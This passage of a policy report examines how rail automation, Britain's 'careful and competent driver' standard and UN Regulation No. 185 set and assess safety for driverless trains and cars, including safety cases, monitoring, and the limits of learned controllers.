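Researchers are using that freedom to apply machine learning to train operation. *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) covers reinforcement learning programs that set a train's speed along the route, including one that balances punctuality against energy savings on high-speed lines and another that adjusts the plan mid-journey after a disturbance. Other work applies learning to scheduling, where a poor decision mainly delays passengers. *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible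 train composition* (2025) deals with rearranging services and the make-up of trains.

ATP does not cover every hazard, however. Several trains accelerating together can pull the voltage in the overhead line below its limit, and a speed check will not prevent that. *Algorithmic Energy Management in Constrained Railway Traction Networks* (2026), a systematic review, found no eligible study of learned control for several trains sharing a power network, and no settled way to verify that such control is safe.

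According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, railways so far use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical, which excludes train protection. They compare the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rates in the table. A model that checked one camera image a second for obstacles with 99 per cent accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour. Many would be harmless, and mistakes often occur in several images in a row, but SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

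One remedy they discuss is a robustness certificate, a proof that the model's answer will stay the same if an image changes by less than a given amount. If the certified margin is too small, the system can switch to a slower method or call a person. The proof helps with noise and minor tampering, but it does not show that the original answer was right. A model that misses a fallen tree could still have a certificate for that wrong answer.

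### When a train stops in a tunnel

The arrangement relies on stopping the train as the safe response to trouble. Stopping is safe where the danger is a collision, but passengers held in a tunnel may leave the train. According to STRMTG, the French state body for the safety of metros and similar transport, after 10 or 15 minutes someone can panic or feel faint and pull the handle that unlocks the doors. Once people are on the track, controllers have to stop other trains nearby, which leaves more passengers waiting.

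On a train with no staff, nobody on board can calm passengers or lead them out. Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix (2025), of Siemens, propose a delay of a few minutes between someone pulling the handle and the doors unlocking, so the control room can assess the situation and speak to the passengers. The delay ends early if the train detects a fire or loses contact with the control room, or if the operator cancels it. Locked doors keep people off the track but could trap them with a danger that the sensors have missed. A tolerable hazard rate for collisions does not help determine how long the delay should be.

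Passengers also expect to see and hear from people. Metro operator RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* lists reliable service, real-time information and a visible human presence among the things that build trust. Copenhagen's metro has stewards on its trains and in its stations, and staffs its control rooms day and night, according to Metro Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In Paris, RATP is preparing line 14 so that a blocked train could reverse to the station behind it, Sortiraparis reports.

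### Why the method transfers badly to roads

ATP can be simple because the track is closed and the signalling system establishes how much of it is clear. A single table in the IEC's *TR 62267-2* (2011) covers the top-level hazards of a driverless metro. No signalling system can guarantee that the next 200 metres of road are free of children, cyclists and fallen ladders, so a car has to detect them with cameras and other sensors, usually through learned software. Safety filters on road vehicles can restrict a driving program much as ATP restricts ATO, but they depend on that learned software to locate obstacles, so the protection itself includes the part that is hardest to verify.

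Stopping is also less safe on a road. A needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash, whereas on a metro it delays passengers by a few minutes, because ATP holds back the train behind. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which tries to apply integrity levels and risk budgets to cars, therefore treats unnecessary hard braking as a separate hazard, and the requirement for avoiding it can be as strict as any in the car standards. Making a car quicker to brake for a possible pedestrian also makes it more likely to brake needlessly, for example for a shadow.

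Converting a yearly risk to an hourly rate is also difficult on roads. The calculation involves dividing the limit among a list of hazards, and on a road nobody can be sure that the list is complete. It also requires an estimate of the chance that each hazard kills someone, which depends on whether the driver behind is paying attention. Even trams, which run on rails, share streets with cars and pedestrians. Europe's Rail's *R2DATO presentation video for UITP stand TRA 2026* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, includes trams in a programme whose target level for 2030 is GoA 4.

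## Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard

British law compares driverless road vehicles with an imagined careful and competent human driver. It sets no failure rate and leaves ministers to work out how that driver would drive. Ministers chose the phrase "careful and competent" after several public consultations. Another consultation, on what the phrase should mean in practice, closed in September 2026.

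### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend reforms to the law, spent four years on automated vehicles and reported in January 2022. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), they put forward three possible standards. A driverless vehicle could be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
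- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

A vehicle can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a driverless car often brakes hard for shadows and the cars behind run into it, the drivers behind usually take the blame. The car might therefore meet the no-fault standard, although no careful person drives like that. A fleet could meet the average-driver standard by preventing many collisions between cars, even if it hit more cyclists than human drivers do.

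Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that driverless vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a safety standard, which made choosing it a political decision.

The government at the time proposed a "competent and careful" standard. Of those who responded, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions, so the 39 per cent is a poor measure of how many people wanted something stricter. Many respondents also asked what a careful and competent driver was, and how the idea applied to a machine.

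### The two tests in the 2024 Act

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In judging whether it is safe, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a published Statement of Safety Principles. Section 2 gives the Statement two aims:

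- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers
- road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles than it would be without them.

A driverless fleet could be as safe as careful drivers without making the roads safer overall. Suppose human drivers in a city cover 100 million miles a year and injure 100 people. Suppose also that careful drivers injure people at half that rate, and that driverless taxis match them. The taxis replace 20 million miles of human driving, which prevents 10 injuries a year. They also draw passengers from trains, which adds 30 million miles of traffic and 15 injuries, so the city's total rises to 105.

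In principle, officials can compare a vehicle with a careful driver before it goes on sale. But its effect on the roads as a whole depends on how people use it, so section 38 of the Act requires a yearly assessment of the fleet. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency will consider the Statement at authorisation, and a separate regulator will do so once vehicles are in use. The Statement does not cover how a vehicle hands control back to a person, and the department also wants to deal with cyber security elsewhere.

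### Six workshops on what the phrase means

In the summer of 2025, the department asked for evidence on what the Statement should contain. According to its summary, it received 80 responses, only 15 of them from individuals. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups.

The Department for Transport also commissioned deliberative workshops, where members of the public could question an expert. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Fifteen drivers and 14 non-drivers came from Leicester, a large city, and the same numbers came from Stirling, a much smaller one. The rural workshops had 15 drivers and 11 non-drivers from Acle and nearby villages in Norfolk. The 84 participants saw casualty statistics, discussed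 driving scenarios and sorted kinds of evidence by how convincing they found them. They also filled in a survey before and after.

| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Careful and competent" is a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles: yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| The standard can apply to both humans and automated vehicles: agree or strongly agree | 54.6% | 89.3% |
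| Neither agree nor disagree | 31.8% | 6.0% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 13.6% | 4.8% |

The sample was small and not nationally representative. The facilitators' explanation of the standard probably also affected the result. They showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The researchers acknowledge that the graph may have increased support beyond what the words alone would have achieved.

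It is still unclear how far above average the standard is. Some participants in Stirling equated it with the top 5 per cent of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers met it. Most of the drivers in the workshops thought most people on the road were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The researchers recommend setting the standard at the level of only the very best drivers. The consultation paper says only that it is higher than the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. A sober, attentive driver of middling skill might meet that description, so participants may have endorsed a stricter standard than the one ministers propose.

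When asked what a careful and competent driver does, people said that such a driver anticipates hazards, leaves space, signals, stays calm and considers others. Few thought in terms of casualty rates, and most knew little about them. Some of the qualities they wanted, such as common sense and intuition, would be hard to write into a requirement. Rural non-drivers wanted driverless vehicles to follow the Highway Code without deviation, but rural drivers wanted them to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it. A developer who penalises a learned controller for crossing a white line could not choose a penalty that suits both groups.

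Participants tended to assume that a careful driver would not crash. When facilitators presented a road incident, participants rarely found enough mitigating circumstances to excuse it, and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The facilitators had already told them that the standard was high, which may have made them stricter. One non-driver in Leicester argued for giving automated cars the same leniency as people. The department considers zero collisions unrealistic, so a vehicle could meet the legal standard and still have crashes that most of these participants would have counted as failures.

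The survey afterwards asked which single kind of evidence people would trust most to show that a vehicle was safe. Independent certification or audit came first, chosen by 35 of the 84. Another 16 chose real-world casualty data, and only 11 chose the comparison the Act requires, with a careful and competent driver. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers, and none suggested that companies should set the standard. Some respondents to the call for evidence similarly worried that the planned approval process relied too much on safety cases written by manufacturers.

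### The ten draft principles

The department published its draft Statement on 17 June 2026. It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, as a minimum, and lists ten principles. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times, driving smoothly and stably even when something unexpected happens
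3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions and maintain safe margins
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services
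9. drive themselves only within their design limits, and have a strategy for when they may exceed them
10. take account of the territory where they operate, including in comparisons with human drivers.

Most of these principles come from behaviours that respondents and workshop participants named. Those on design limits and territory cover matters specific to automated vehicles.

The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the VCA to adapt its examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, which officials will use first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the country's training programme for driving examiners. A Leicester participant who had been a driving instructor for 22 years also proposed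 an experienced instructor as the benchmark. An examiner can tell whether a car hesitates too long at a roundabout, but a test drive will include few emergencies.

### Turning three principles into measurements

The principles contain no numbers, so engineers and regulators would have to choose them. Stable control looks easiest to measure. An evaluator could push a simulated car off its path and check that each swing is smaller than the last.

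Respondents to the call for evidence suggested counting harsh braking and swerving. These counts are harder to interpret, because an evaluator would need to know what the car was braking for. A car that brakes hard for a child is doing what the principle on hazards requires. If a developer's reward penalised every hard stop equally, training could make the car slower to brake for the child.

Some respondents wanted vehicles to respond to hazards in less than 1.6 seconds, the time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver to notice something and respond. At 50 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in that time. It would travel only 7 metres if its system responded in half a second. But response time measures only what happens after a hazard appears, and a careful driver also slows down beside parked vans in case a child steps out.

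To measure anticipation, an evaluator could check whether the car can always stop within the distance it can see to be clear, which is the condition that train protection enforces on a metro. If the clear distance is 15 metres and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to respond must stay below about 26 km/h. A machine that responds in half a second could travel at 41 km/h and stop in the same distance. A standard of equivalence seems to allow the machine to use its whole advantage to go faster, although many workshop participants expected faster reactions to make the vehicles safer than people.

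The draft principle on risk to groups rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in that risk and doesn't define the word. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance injures 40 and 24. Total injuries fall from 120 to 64, but injuries to cyclists rise by a fifth. The consultation paper states that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule this fleet out. Under the draft principle, however, the operator could argue that four more injured cyclists are proportionate to 60 fewer injured car occupants.

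Many respondents wanted collision figures broken down by type of road user. But with numbers this small, a rise from 20 to 24 could easily be chance, and detecting a real change for horse riders might take many years. Tests of the vehicle's perception could give earlier warning. Respondents were concerned that sensors might miss children because of their height or fail to identify wheelchair users, and that vision systems might work less well for people who are not white. An evaluator could run the same simulated crossing with different pedestrians and compare how far away the system detects each one.

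A developer training a controller would also have to measure and limit harm to each group separately. If the only constraint is a limit on average harm, the controller can meet it while harming cyclists more, as long as it harms everyone else less.

### Human data and imitation learning

Under Principle 10, anyone who judges a vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers, or by using data derived from them, should use data from comparable locations and circumstances. The data should also be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

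This standard sets a stricter benchmark than the average human driver. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and that people who are drunk, distracted or breaking the rules drive 10 million of those miles and have 30 of the crashes. The other drivers have 70 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 78 per 100 million. A driverless fleet with 85 crashes per 100 million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. To calculate this benchmark for real roads, a regulator would need to know how many miles people drive while distracted, which crash records do not show. The consultation paper supports its case with American crash figures from Waymo, a robotaxi company, but those figures would not meet principle 10 without some adjustment for British roads and drivers.

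Imitation learning also uses human data, but for training. As drafted, principle 10 covers the data used to assess a vehicle and does not mention training data. A developer could apparently train a program on recordings from California, provided that the evidence for its safety came from suitable drivers and places. The distinction is less clear if the developer tests the program by measuring how closely its path matches a recorded human driver's. The recordings are then part of the safety evidence, so principle 10 would presumably apply to them.

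Selecting suitable recordings would be difficult. Speeding shows up in a vehicle's position log, but detecting phone use may require a camera facing the driver, and tiredness is even harder to detect. A strict filter would also remove some useful examples. A driver who edges over the line at a red light to let an ambulance through is breaking the law, but the recording may be one of the few that show anyone making room for an ambulance.

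The criteria in principle 10 describe a careful driver but not necessarily a competent one, so even perfect filtering would leave out part of the standard. A new driver can be sober, attentive and law-abiding but still misjudge a gap in traffic. A program trained to imitate drivers who meet the criteria would also copy the errors of the less skilled ones. Respondents pointed out that 20 per cent of collisions involve a driver aged 17 to 24, and drivers in the Stirling workshop thought the benchmark should include experience.

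### The argument over a number

Some people wanted the Statement to include a numerical target, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, matching the safest few per cent of drivers, or being ten times safer.

The department's main objection is a lack of data. If careful drivers killed or seriously injured one person every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a casualty to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, puts the number of vehicles on test in the capital at a couple of dozen. If 24 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need about 34 years to cover that distance. The department adds that collision rates differ between types of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that nobody can know a vehicle's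 casualty rate when it is authorised, because it has not yet been in use.

These are good reasons not to make a casualty rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no target later, when fleets are large. The department will need a human benchmark anyway, because the yearly assessment must consider whether the vehicles have made the roads safer. It already has a target for the roads as a whole, a 65 per cent cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035. The workshop researchers also recommended defining robust outcome measures, but the draft Statement adds none to the two aims in the Act.

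Casualty figures could also reveal faults that a test of behaviour misses. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. One objection in the responses was that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. If shared software mishandles an unusual junction, the flaw affects every car in the fleet that passes through, rather than the single car affected when a careful driver misreads it.

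Other respondents wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent", whether or not it was expressed as a number. They argued that matching human drivers means accepting the current number of deaths, that the technology can do better, and that the public judges machines more harshly than people. Some noted that rail and aviation are scrutinized more strictly.

Ministers replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours suggested for it were also suggested for careful and competent driving. This argument is not very strong, because the department also found no clear definition of "careful and competent". Its argument about delay is stronger. The UN regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase, so a stricter British standard would add requirements for developers, slow authorisation and delay any reduction in deaths. RAND's model supports that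 reasoning if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace. One respondent also feared that very cautious vehicles would provoke nearby drivers to behave aggressively.

### Since the consultation closed

The consultation on the draft Statement closed on 9 September 2026. Industry bodies have largely welcomed the draft. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the intelligent-transport association ITS UK, supports it as a foundation for regulation. The technology trade body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, backs the level of the standard and the choice of behaviours over numerical targets. It also wants further guidance and a public map showing where the wider rules cover concerns the Statement leaves out, such as cyber security.

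The law firm Stewarts asked for firmer wording in the draft. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that the firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft has them "seek" to do so. The firm also considers the phrase "being considerate" around pedestrians and cyclists too weak for a standard that is meant to be high.

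In London, the dispute is partly about who decides. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined criteria for allowing driverless passenger services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, welcomed the report's call for more local democratic accountability and complained that central government is dictating the timetable. techUK replied that local consent works best when it follows the national framework.

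The department is analysing the responses, and Parliament must approve the final Statement before it takes effect. techUK expects a further consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework around the turn of the year, and the department expects to have that framework in place in the second half of 2027. One part of the Act will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027, when marketing a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" without authorisation will become an offence for companies, punishable by up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026).

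## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN's new rules for driverless road vehicles also use the phrase "careful and competent", with the adjectives reversed. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle rules. The regulation is for countries, such as those in the EU, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither sets a crash rate that would prove a system meets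 this standard.

### Two treaties and two dates

There are two texts because there are two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that wins approval in one can sell in the others, which rely on the first authority's judgement. Switzerland asked in January whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that only accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore admit cars based on an assessment that its own officials could not have carried out.

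Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 Agreement object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

The Global Technical Regulation has no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, countries in the 1998 Agreement are supposed to start that process after a vote in favour. A country that finds it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing.

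### What the vehicle must do

The requirements cover ordinary driving (nominal situations), situations with a risk of collision (critical), and those in which part of the vehicle or its driving system stops working properly (failure).

In ordinary driving, an automated driving system must not cause a collision, and it must detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, quotes both requirements from the January draft. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) lists others, including obeying traffic rules, reacting properly to priority vehicles and not disrupting traffic unreasonably. The last requirement would count against a taxi that stops in a busy lane whenever it cannot determine how to proceed.

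If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to make it less severe. Afterwards, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that in much of the country such an agent may take a long time to arrive.

After a serious failure, or when it leaves its ODD, the vehicle must reach a *mitigated* risk condition, the final UN text's term for a minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposed guidance in April that would require ADS features to aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules on the way, whether or not they rely on a person who is ready to take over.

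Before a person takes over, the ADS must check that they are awake and correctly seated. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September and October that the ADS should also give up control gradually and take it back if the car is not under safe control. They also want it to switch off any entertainment that the car permits only during automated driving.

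Before the regulation's adoption, Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. Experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that they agreed to return to the question in July.

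### Checks on the manufacturer and its simulator

An assessor can watch only a small sample of a vehicle's driving, so the UN rules also cover its manufacturer. Each manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. If a supplier changes the coating on a camera lens, for instance, the system should ensure that an engineer checks whether the camera still detects pedestrians at night. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

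The Alliance for Automotive Innovation correctly argues that good procedures set no minimum level of safety. A company could follow every procedure and still release a car that brakes too late. But auditors can find that a company never investigates its near misses, which a test drive would not show. The Alliance also objects that the draft did not specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need, and this objection is harder to answer.

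Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, and show that the simulator is credible. Suppose a car needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet track, but only 14 in the simulator. If the simulated car stops a metre short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit them. The manufacturer has to find such differences and identify the conditions the simulator reproduces too poorly for its results to count.

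The draft even covers the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer authorities to check the tools' outputs. Comparing outputs with track results is a more direct check, but it works only for situations that someone has repeated on a track. Developers use simulators largely for situations they cannot safely repeat, and for those an assessor has to rely more on how carefully people built the model.

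Britain and the European Commission have proposed a similar approach for virtual tests under other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on the proposal left open how to define levels of credibility and what safety margins to require.

### A safety case for yielding at crossings

The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case. Under the UN rules, the safety case contains a description of the system, the safety concept and a structured argument, and someone independent must review it. An authority then assesses it and may run its own tests.

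A small part of one might look like this, with invented figures. The manufacturer claims that its driverless taxi yields to pedestrians at marked crossings throughout its ODD, which covers city driving at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain. If the taxi takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The manufacturer divides the claim into five parts.

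| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The taxi detects pedestrians at a crossing from at least 31 metres away | 20,000 recorded approaches; detection came too late in 12 |
| It recognises which of them are about to cross | Predictions compared with what 5,000 recorded pedestrians did next |
| It stops before the crossing | 3,000 simulated approaches and 200 on a track |
| When a parked van hides the kerb, it slows enough to stop within the distance it can see | 500 simulated approaches with a hidden pedestrian |
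| If a camera fails, it still yields or stops safely | Track tests in which engineers disconnect each camera in turn |

The assessor sorts the 20,000 recordings by weather and finds that every night-time approach was on a dry road. The ODD includes rain at night, when headlights reflect off the road surface. The first sub-claim therefore has no support in those conditions, a gap that the high overall success rate had hidden.

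Suppose new recordings show that on wet nights the taxi detects pedestrians from only 20 metres. The manufacturer could exclude wet nights from the ODD, improve the detector, or limit the taxi to 38 km/h in those conditions, which would bring its stopping distance down to about 19 metres. The speed limit would need its own sub-claim that the taxi can detect when it is driving on a wet night.

Even with that gap closed, 12 late detections remain in 20,000 approaches. At that rate, a fleet that met pedestrians at a million crossings would have about 600. Most would probably end with nothing worse than hard braking, but the UN texts still require someone to decide whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, and they give no numerical threshold for that decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo approaches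 it by assessing the residual risk of each new deployment.

### Monitoring and recording after approval

A safety case is partly a prediction, so manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use. They must notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant occurrences, and report periodically on wider trends.

The draft's thresholds are contentious. It counts injuries that need medical attention, a category the Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also counts crashes after which the vehicle needs a tow, though a vehicle with an ADS may be undrivable after minor sensor damage. Consumer Reports wants more detail, including whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether a remote worker was helping, and how many miles the fleet drove, which is needed to judge whether its number of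 crashes is high or low.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out in April that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition but stopped in an unsafe place. It also did not require one when the vehicle came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A taxi that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore go unreported if nothing hit it.

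Crashes are rare, so the European Commission is studying measures that might give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission tested several on an American data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832.

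Despite these good scores, the measure would work poorly as an alarm. With typical distributions, a score of 0.883 means that a threshold catching 80 per cent of crashes would also flag 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would produce about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. The measure is more useful for tracking a whole fleet, where a rise in the share of short gaps after a software update would be worth investigating.

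Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system that records safety-related information about the ADS. Manufacturers must protect the data against tampering, make it retrievable through an electronic interface in a standard format, and supply whatever an investigator needs to interpret it.

### Why there is no pass mark

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A single test would be awkward to apply across the two kinds of legal system and across different vehicles. A motorway lorry and a city taxi, for example, face few of the same difficult situations. Developers could also tune a system to any fixed list of tests. According to a US rulemaking notice quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the data, methods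 and metrics for ADS performance standards do not yet exist.

A single crash rate would not solve this. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test, partly because it is hard to find comparable data on human drivers and partly because total risk can fall while some people's risk rises. Without a pass mark, however, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

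Draft guidance on the two texts explains how a manufacturer might apply the "competent and careful" standard. In May, Britain proposed wording that described two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

A manufacturer using a reference driver compares the ADS with a model of a careful human driver. Suppose the model driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping from 50 km/h then takes 30 metres. If a child steps out 35 metres ahead, the model stops in time, so the ADS must too. At 25 metres the model hits the child, so a collision would not by itself put the ADS below the standard. The comparison gives a clear result but, like a limit on response time, does not test whether the ADS anticipates hazards. UN Regulation No. 157, an older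 rule on automated lane keeping, contains a numerical driver model of this kind.

The behaviour-based approach starts from a list of what a careful driver does, such as Britain's ten draft principles. It can cover anticipation and courtesy, but someone still has to set numerical thresholds for judging a vehicle's behaviour.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that later wording treats "competent and careful" as a general concept and presumes neither approach to be better. Manufacturers may combine them, but should explain their choice and how it accounts for national differences. Any data on human drivers need to be suitably selected and interpreted. Because manufacturers can choose the comparison that suits their product, an assessor should ask what the other approach would have shown.

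WP.29 will not vote on the guidance until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If No. 185 enters into force in January, the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

### Learned controllers and software updates

The drafters aimed for requirements that favour no particular technology, so the same ones apply to a trained model and to a program of hand-written rules. They cover what the vehicle does and what the manufacturer can demonstrate, and leave the training objective to the developer.

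Turning the regulation's requirements into a training objective is difficult. To train a car that "shall not cause a collision", the developer would have to count only the collisions that the car causes, which requires a rule for assigning blame that a simulator can apply millions of times. If every collision counted and the limit were zero, a simulator that included careless drivers who run into the car might meet that limit only by keeping the car parked.

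Testing is also harder for an end-to-end system, in which a single model interprets camera images and chooses the manoeuvre. The safety case for crossings had separate sub-claims for detecting pedestrians, predicting their movements and stopping. An end-to-end model may have no separate detector to test. Without one, an assessor who sees the car fail to stop cannot tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or wrongly predicted that she would wait.

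Japan raised this problem in October. Its paper lists limited visibility into how an end-to-end system makes decisions, and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the paper proposes that the drafting group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. For now, manufacturers can submit end-to-end systems if they can build a convincing case.

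A software update can invalidate a safety case. If engineers retrain the taxi's detector on data from wet nights, training adjusts numbers throughout the model, which may then recognise pedestrians slightly later in sunshine. Evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one, so the engineers would need to repeat the daytime tests as well. A separate UN regulation, No. 156, covers how manufacturers manage updates, and WP.29's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to it in September.

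The Netherlands has proposed an additional "AI management system" that would cover training data, model development, changes to the model and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal aims to regulate AI through a company's processes, avoiding product-specific AI tests and a new approval for every model update. Improvements would reach the road faster, but companies would do more of the assessment themselves.

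### Objections from consumers, officials and carmakers

NHTSA invited comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation in January 2026. Consumer Reports and the car industry agreed that "competent and careful" lacks objective criteria, but they wanted different remedies.

Consumer Reports wants measurable criteria and independent assessment, because otherwise a safety case could become paperwork checked only by its author. It cites its own national survey, in which 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for driverless vehicles than for ordinary ones and 3 per cent wanted less strict ones. On a separate question, 79 per cent supported a "vision test" to show that the vehicle detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver does. The UN rules require evidence of that ability but do not set a standard test for it.

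The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the text, but would drop the comparison with a human driver until researchers can measure it, and rely on the absence of unreasonable risk in the meantime. This would not solve the measurement problem, because "unreasonable risk" has no numerical definition either. The term does have the advantage of being familiar to American lawyers, since US vehicle safety law already uses it.

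Carmakers also object to the absolute ban on causing collisions, because sensors can be blocked, other road users are unpredictable and braking has physical limits. The ban covers only collisions the car causes, so it leaves out many crashes that are someone else's fault. The objection is stronger when a car drives properly but has mud thrown over its sensors, because people could argue at length about what caused the crash.

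They disagree most over who should check a safety case. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to review safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages, and that manufacturers should be able to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate. The AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, wants third-party review, public summaries of safety cases and an international database of incidents. If the Alliance is right about capacity, authorities need outside experts even more, though there may be too few at first.

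The Alliance also fears that injured people's lawyers would obtain safety cases and use them in court. A safety case is most useful when engineers write down their doubts, and they may write down fewer if each one could become evidence against their employer. But these documents might be an injured person's only way to find out what the company knew.

Officials have also found faults in the regulation since its adoption. Britain reported in September that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Japan wants driverless vehicles to carry a marker lamp, partly to improve social acceptance. It cites surveys in four countries in which about 70 per cent of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a vehicle was driving itself.

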